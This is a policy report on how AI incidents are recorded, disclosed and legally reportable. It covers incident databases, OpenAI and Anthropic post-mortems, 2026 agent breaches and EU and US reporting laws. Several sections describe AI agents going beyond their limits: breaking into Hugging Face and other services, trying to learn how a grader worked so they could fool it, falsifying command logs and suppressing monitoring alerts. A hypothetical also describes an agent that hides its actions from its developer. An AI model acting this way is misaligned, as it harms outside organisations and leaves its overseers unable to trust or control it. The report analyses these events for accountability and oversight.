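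The incident databases contributed almost nothing to this result because they only set a minimum for the amount of harm, and a minimum of a few cases, or even 110,025, hardly constrains an estimate in the millions. The researchers could not classify the trend for deepfake scams and cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported.

### What the databases are good for

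Incident databases are most useful for finding precedents. The AI Incident Database's rules now include standing instructions for invented citations in court filings, cloned-voice scams and driverless cars that obstruct emergency vehicles, because editors see these so often. A law firm that reads a dozen records of invented citations before giving its staff a drafting tool will know to guard against that mistake, though it can't learn from them how often the mistake happens. The owner of an online shop could likewise search for incidents involving refund agents.

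Records can also expose gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, all of which involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures in which nobody attacked the agent, including Replit's. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still fail in any of those ways. Even an incomplete database can be used this way, because one documented failure is enough to show that a test is missing.

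Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) judged in *Message Incoming* that databases built from media reports were better suited to public accountability than to government analysis, and that they probably held a small fraction of all incidents. The databases have since grown and researchers have added better labels, but the data still depend mostly on what people choose to publish.

Percentages calculated within a database are no more reliable as failure rates than its totals. In the Agent Incident Registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants, counting only generative systems that acted themselves. These figures do not show that autonomy makes agents about seven times as dangerous, because the registry mixes failures in use with researchers' demonstrations, and the mix differs between the two groups. Across the whole registry,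 179 of the 202 records of failures and attacks in use involved real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. One security website supplied 75 of the 336 records behind the 54% and 8% figures, and none of those 75 involved real harm.

The causes of incidents are even harder to determine. Kumar and colleagues left the effectiveness of safeguards and the permissions of an agent's tools out of their analysis because too few sources described them, though an investigator would want these facts first. Because the AI Incident Database records allegations, even a hundred entries in which a model is blamed do not establish that it was at fault in any of them.

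These databases omit failures that companies keep private, however common those failures are. If an AI agent causes the same €4,000 loss at a hundred shops and none of them makes it public, the agent's developer might be the only one to hear from all of them.

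## What developers have disclosed about their own failures

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed post-mortems of faults in their products, and in 2026 several developers admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These accounts contain facts that no journalist or customer could have found, but the developers mostly decided what to include and when to publish.

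### Three accounts of a product that got worse

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first notice "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

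The second account explains why OpenAI released the update. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to rely on the users' response. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision. Of the changes combined in the update, it mainly suspected a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

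OpenAI didn't estimate how many people talked to the faulty version during its few days in use, or how many acted on what it told them. Its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither the notice nor the longer account gives a figure for the faulty version.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that ran the Claude models made some answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer documents, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software discard the most likely next word.

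Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also struggled to find examples of the problem because Anthropic's privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not reported.

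For the server mix-up, Anthropic published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

These percentages are compatible because one person sends many requests. If each request had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The real pattern was more uneven, because a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it. A reader who saw only the 0.8% might have thought the fault trivial. Anthropic gave no similar figures for the other two faults, but it gave dates and model names for all three. A shop whose refund agent ran on Sonnet 4 that August could therefore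 work out which refunds to recheck.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another decline to three changes to the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write briefly, which made its code worse.

| | OpenAI: sycophancy | Anthropic: servers | Anthropic: Claude Code |
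|---|---|---|---|
| Faults began | 24 April 2025 | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 |
| Faults ended | About 29 April | 2 to 18 September | 7, 10 and 20 April |
| Full account | 2 May | 17 September | 23 April |
| First warning | Some testers, before release | Users | Users |
| Share affected | No figure | Figures for one fault of three | No figure |
| Promised repairs | Tests for sycophancy; power to block a release over behaviour | More sensitive tests, run continuously on live systems | Broader tests of every change to the standing instructions; slower releases |

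In 2025, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, but in 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The earlier promise was mainly about servers, and the new faults were in the product, so Anthropic had not simply broken its word. But it still relied on complaints to discover the problem. When it finally ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction to write briefly.

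Anthropic responded to the charge that it had not been open with users by saying it had documented the causes "in full" (Fortune, 2026). That is fair with regard to the causes, but the 2026 account doesn't give the share of users or requests affected, so readers can't tell how large the problem was. In this respect it is less informative than the 2025 account.

Early notices can also be slightly wrong. In *Model output quality* (2025), a running log on its public status page, Anthropic wrote on 12 September that it saw no ongoing issues. Five days later, it reported in its post-mortem that some requests on Google's cloud had been misrouted until 16 September. The error hardly mattered, because these were fewer than one in 250,000 requests, but it could be corrected only because Anthropic published a second, fuller account.

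Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Readers can therefore infer little from three good post-mortems about how many similar faults the two companies fixed without disclosing them.

### When agents broke into other organisations

The agent incidents of 2026 were more serious than a decline in quality because they involved organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. In the best-documented incident, in July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability.

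Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases involved three organisations and dated back to April. Google confirmed a case of its own in September, after press reports.

The last case in the table involves Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to data from the agency and three other systems. Australia's prime minister called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no indication that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data.

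A dash means that none of the accounts cited here gives the answer.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When authorities were told | When the public was told | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | — | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
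| Meta's case | — | — | — | 5 August | Meta |
| Google's case | — | — | — | September | The press |
| Services Australia (OpenAI's agent) | June | August | Mid-September | — | — |

The two OpenAI cases show different kinds of delay. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, then said so publicly the next day. In the Australian case, it knew in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, a delay of between ten days and six weeks. UA.News gives no reason for the wait. Better monitoring would shorten the first kind of delay but not the second, which depends on the company deciding to report what it knows.

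The Australian case is also the only one in the table with a date on which a government was notified. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline of 16 events between May and July, none of which is a notice to an authority. OpenAI may have notified one without listing it, and the law may or may not have required it to.

Even the date on which a developer "knew" can be hard to fix. OpenAI had several warnings before 20 July:

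- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board, and decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. It removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected software, and OpenAI then resumed the tests.
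- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion, which it suspected was the work of an AI agent.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the breach a day later.

If a company knows something as soon as one of its teams has seen it, OpenAI knew that its agents were escaping their limits about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. That may well be true, but it would still mean the company failed to share the information internally. If such ignorance were an excuse, companies could more easily avoid a duty to report what they "know".

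The public account also changed during the investigation. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. This was accurate about the alert of 19 July, but the statement gave no indication that there had been warnings since May. OpenAI called the findings preliminary, and it disclosed the missed warnings five weeks later.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an executive at one affected company, the cloud computing company Modal Labs, confirmed the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed something belonging to a Modal customer. OpenAI named Modal in its August account of the incident.

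Other developers' cases are much harder to assess because less is known about them. The table lists five, but according to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, in a report on frontier risks.

### What the August reports established

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published a separate 91-page report the same day. Together, the reports contain far more information than any earlier account of an AI incident in which the developer was at fault, although neither covers everything an outsider would want to know.

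OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 of them on the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but joined anyway.

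In a shorter post about the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal research model. In its first statement, OpenAI named both models without saying which did more, so a customer could easily have overestimated the product's role.

The independent report also suggested a different motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had wanted to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers before the attack. The agents feared that an automatic grader would reject answers they had reached by cheating, and mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had found the answers.

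In its August account, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a main cause of the agents' behavior, but it also acknowledges that concerns about the grader led many of them to continue. This matters for prevention because moving the solutions somewhere safer would not stop an agent that already has the answer.

OpenAI disclosed several things that reflect badly on it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which could have taught them to do it again. Few companies would volunteer this finding, and outsiders could not have discovered it. OpenAI also admitted that it could have responded sooner based on earlier signals.

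The investigators from METR and Redwood checked only part of this story. OpenAI defined the period they examined, which ran mostly from 7 to 13 July, and three people spent a total of six days at its offices. Their agreement excluded:

- the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May;
- the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- how much damage the agents did;
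- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and of its planned repairs.

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm what it said. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the missed warnings and for the statement that the breach did not affect its customer data. There is a second source for the damage to Hugging Face, which published its own post-mortem in late July.

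OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the independent report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they took no payment. They also had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which is much better evidence than investigators usually get.

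Even those transcripts may not be fully reliable, because the agents tried to falsify them. In at least 96, an agent ran one command and made the log show another. All of these seemed to be small trials that were easy to spot, and the investigators never saw an agent alter the master copy. But after the period they examined, the agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. This is a serious gap because, without the prompt, readers can't tell whether the agents broke an explicit instruction to leave outside systems alone or exploited the lack of one. The Replit case has the same gap, since the instructions in force are known only from the customer's account.

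### How rarely incidents reach investors

Public companies in the United States already have to disclose events that could matter to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether companies report AI incidents in their regulatory filings. They matched 307 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched what each company had filed in the 12 months after the incident, including its annual and quarterly reports and its notices of major events.

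| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology and the same harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| A more loosely related warning | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents (2.3%) were traceable. For most of the others, an investor would have read that AI might cause problems without learning that it already had.

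Incidents generally appeared in the filings because they involved money or a formal legal process. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its driverless taxi business. Chincholikar and Chawla did not detect a tendency for companies to disclose more severe incidents more often. Two of the 42 most severe incidents were traceable in the filings, compared with five of the other 265, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

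The result does not show that companies broke the law. The test in securities law is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important, and an error that ruins one family's life may make no difference to the accounts of a company the size of Alphabet. The figures fit this explanation, but there are too few cases to give more than a hint. Among the five companies with the most incidents, 3 of 254 incidents were traceable, compared with 4 of 53 among the other sixteen companies, for which the same loss would usually matter more.

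The 2.3% is also only a rough guide because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the sample, and because the database records allegations, some of which the companies may dispute. The general conclusion is secure for this sample, since the share of incidents that investors could not trace stayed between 92.5% and 99% across many variations of the analysis, such as longer search periods and different ways of matching companies.

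The study also excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both private, so most of the agent incidents of 2026 would not have appeared in securities filings even if every listed company had disclosed everything.

### What companies have promised

In their published safety policies, developers describe how they look for failures. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the policies of eleven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

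| Practice | Policies that describe it explicitly |
|---|---|
| Paying outsiders who find flaws | 8 of 11 |
| Monitoring users | 7 of 11 |
| Channels for outsiders to report problems | 6 of 11 |
| Monitoring the system's output | 6 of 11 |
| Ways for employees to raise concerns | 4 of 11 |
| Tracing output back to the system that produced it | 2 of 11 |

About half of the policies also describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Meta's policy was not explicit about any of the practices in the survey. Sidhu and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy mentioned a response plan without explaining how it works. In the Hugging Face case, information about what one team saw in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes centralising the company's incident response.

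The survey covers only what companies have published, so a company with a vague policy may do more in practice than one with a detailed policy. It also covers only systems already in use. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so a developer could have followed an excellent policy of this kind and still missed it. Almost all of these practices help the company collect information, and none of them requires it to tell the public what it has learned.

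In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For three Chinese developers, it listed legal duties to report unlawful content to the authorities, but these mostly concern what users see, not dangerous behaviour by a model. These findings predate the agent incidents of 2026, and the companies may have changed their policies since.

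Some of the companies had made narrower promises. Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model's abilities posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so a model that caused an accident without crossing the relevant threshold would not trigger either.

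The institute also credits OpenAI and Anthropic with regularly reporting on misuse. Their reports describe how fraudsters, hackers and propagandists have tried to exploit the companies' models and what the companies did to stop them. These reports are useful, and easier to write than a post-mortem because the blame falls on people outside the company.

After a failure, companies mostly promise to prevent the next one. In its post-mortem on sycophancy, OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. Anthropic opened an account on X in 2026 to explain its decisions about Claude Code. But none of the three product post-mortems includes a promise to disclose future failures by a deadline or to state how many people they affected.

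OpenAI's decision to let METR and Redwood examine the Hugging Face breach was also a one-off, though the investigators hope it will set a precedent. METR wants developers to routinely open their most serious incidents to independent investigation. After the Services Australia case, the Australian government agreed to consider requiring developers to report AI security incidents to the authorities within a fixed time.

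## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

No federal law in the United States generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026). Existing duties come from the European Union, a few US states, and general rules such as investor protection rules. Most apply only after something has gone badly wrong.

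| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Public companies |
| What triggers the duty | A serious incident | A serious incident | A critical safety incident | A cyber incident that matters to investors |
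| Near misses | No | Only as background to a serious incident | Only some cases of deception | No |
| Internal use | Not research and testing before release | Yes under the Code; the Act excludes research before release | Yes | Yes, if it matters to investors |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Four business days |
| Who receives the report | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Investors, through a public filing |
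| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised, combined information from 2027 | The filing |
| Maximum penalty | Set by national law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Varies |

The shop's €4,000 refund would probably trigger none of these duties.

### A duty that applies to almost nothing yet

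Article 73 covers companies that put a high-risk AI system on the EU market under their own name. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and safety components in products such as lifts. These companies must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

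Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition of a serious incident. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
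- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss leads to none of these, so Article 73 does not cover it.

In July 2026, the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed much of the Act but apparently not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponed rules are in the first three sections of Chapter III, and everything else not already in force applied from 2 August 2026.

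But the EU postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. It applies to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Suppose a hiring tool illegally rejects women in March 2027. Article 73 would apply, but the rule that makes the tool high-risk would not. The provider would have a strong argument that it did not have to report the incident, though a regulator might read the Act differently.

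The guidance on Article 73 also seems to be unfinished. The European Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. When the Commission later proposed the Omnibus, it still listed guidance on reporting serious incidents as "under preparation", and A&O Shearman's July 2026 timetable does not mention a final version. Companies particularly need guidance on the word "indirectly". The Act does not specify how long a chain of events can be before the harm stops counting, for example when a credit-scoring tool wrongly refuses a loan and the applicant then loses her home.

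### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 matters more for the companies that train the most capable models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and A&O Shearman does not list it among the postponed rules. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is in this category. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

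Article 55 requires these companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal quotes it, without giving a number of days. The Code of Practice supplies the numbers. Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs must send an initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
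- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that does not sign must still report, and would have to persuade the AI Office that its interpretation of "undue delay" was reasonable.

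The period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. After the initial report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so a slow repair postpones the full analysis of the cause, and the Code sets no limit on that delay.

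Under the Code, developers report patterns of near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. If an agent nearly shuts down a hospital's power ten times but never causes a serious incident, the developer doesn't have to report those near misses under the Code.

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty to report. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

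### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law sets a much higher threshold for harm but, unusually, also covers one kind of event in which nobody is hurt. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These "frontier developers" must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, has the same deadlines.

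Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident must result in death or bodily injury. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, and the other is loss of control of the model.

A third kind is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists weapons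 as an alternative to mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

Finally, developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law exempts deception during tests designed to elicit it.

SB 53 clearly covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But an incident report can be brief, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, so the state could receive an early guess and never get a correction. The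 EU's Code requires much more, including a root cause analysis.

The law requires all frontier developers to report, but its civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% in the EU. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

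### New York, Illinois and the securities rule

CalMatters describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's law, though deadlines can differ. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported in April 2026 that the Act would take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the agent incidents of summer 2026.

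A developer that discovers a reportable incident on 1 March 2027 could have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. It would probably prepare its first account in time for New York's deadline, but could still withhold that account from California until the later deadline.

The US securities rule requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The four days start when the company makes that decision, even if it discovered the incident earlier. According to Merken and Scarcella, the disclosure must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances. This is the only duty in the table that automatically gives outsiders an account of a particular event, because the disclosure is public. However, the rule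 applies to few of the relevant developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are private.

Other laws that weren't written for AI also cover some AI incidents. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But these laws might not apply if an agent breaks into a server and reads only source code.

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

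At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office also told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
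|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | No: nobody reported a death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No: the conduct fits, but the known harm is far below the threshold |
| Loss of control | No: control was arguably lost, but nobody reported a death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Unclear |

Snow's statement is clearly right about three of the four. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but only if the attack does enormous damage.

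Whether the law required a report for deception is much harder to decide. The false log entries that METR and Redwood found look like a deceptive technique, and a developer relies on its logs for monitoring. The law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. Mission Local's summary, which says the law covers incidents outside an evaluation, makes the exception sound broader than it is.

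The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The argument that it did is that agents that attack an outside company and can also falsify their logs would be harder to stop next time. However, the falsifications seem to have been small, obvious trials. The statute's wording also favours OpenAI because it requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the risk, so it may not be enough that the same agents also did something dangerous.

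I think a reasonable official could decide this either way. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known about the false logs. His statement is evidence of how the office read the law in early August, but it isn't a court ruling.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He described the breach as one of 80 known incidents. CBS News mentions no claim under SB 53, although only Bonta can enforce that law, so the lawsuit does not seem to raise the question of which incidents developers must report.

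Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### The same breach under EU rules

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which cites a European Commission video. The brief doesn't give the date of the notice or the legal provision under which OpenAI sent it. EU regulators therefore received some information that California's law may not have required, but it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to send it.

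Article 73 was not the reason, because it did not yet apply in July and a model being tested for hacking ability does not count as a high-risk system under the Act.

The case for reporting is strong under the Code, because its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. But the Act's definition of a serious incident takes precedence over the Code, and the four harms it lists do not include cyberattacks. A developer could argue that an attack counts only if it also seriously harms property or violates fundamental-rights law, for instance by exposing personal data.

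The Act also excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion could cover the unreleased research model behind most of the breach, and OpenAI could argue that it never intended to test anything in the real world. A regulator could reply that the agents reached the real world regardless of intent, and that Commitment 9 covers a model's entire lifecycle. OpenAI notified the authorities, so the question did not have to be settled.

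Even if the Commission had concluded that OpenAI reported too late in July, it did not yet have the power to fine the company under Article 101.

### An agent that hides something and harms nobody

Suppose a developer's staff use an unreleased agent to write software. One night the agent uses a password that nobody gave it, switches off the alert that would have notified the security team, and reports that all monitoring is working normally. An engineer discovers this the next morning, and nothing is missing or damaged.

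The EU rules would probably not require a report, because none of the four harms has occurred. The Code's definition of deception covers evading oversight, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting it. The event is a near miss at most, and the developer would mention it only if it later seemed connected to a serious incident. The securities rule would apply only if the company was listed and thought investors would care.

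SB 53 might require a report, because the agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke deception. It depends on whether the risk of catastrophe materially increased. If the password opened a database of test results, the developer could reasonably decide that it had not. If the password opened the store that holds the model's weights, the case for reporting would be much stronger, since an agent that could copy itself elsewhere would be far harder to control.

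The law doesn't define "materially increased", and the developer is the first to decide whether an incident meets that standard. If it decides against reporting, the state will probably never learn that there was a possible incident. Members of the public can also file reports, but they cannot see what happens inside the company. Employees are the best check, and SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law.

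OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the attorney general's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The ability to suppress alerts is not necessarily reportable, but using it to deceive the developer might be. Reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

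### How little the public will see

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

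If the first annual report contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether developers had none that met the threshold or had some and did not report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the report contains two or three incidents, anonymity may require leaving out most of the details that would make them useful to other developers.

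The EU promises the public even less information about incidents. The Code's limited duty to publish summaries does not cover incident reports, and the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what a developer sends to the AI Office. GovAI says the EU also does not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents across the industry, so another company could repeat a mistake that regulators already know about.

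The California Legislature's reason for keeping incident reports confidential is that publishing one could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but it is weaker a year after the repair. SB 53 already has a more flexible rule for other documents. Developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. They may remove sensitive details, but must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. The public can therefore read a summary of a large developer's risk assessment, but not its incident reports.

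Secrecy is not inevitable, as the published US crash reports for automated vehicles show.

### Proposals before legislators

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. Their report, dated 16 November, goes well beyond incident reporting. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency, the proposals would let the state halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. After each such order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Licensed outside organisations would test models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

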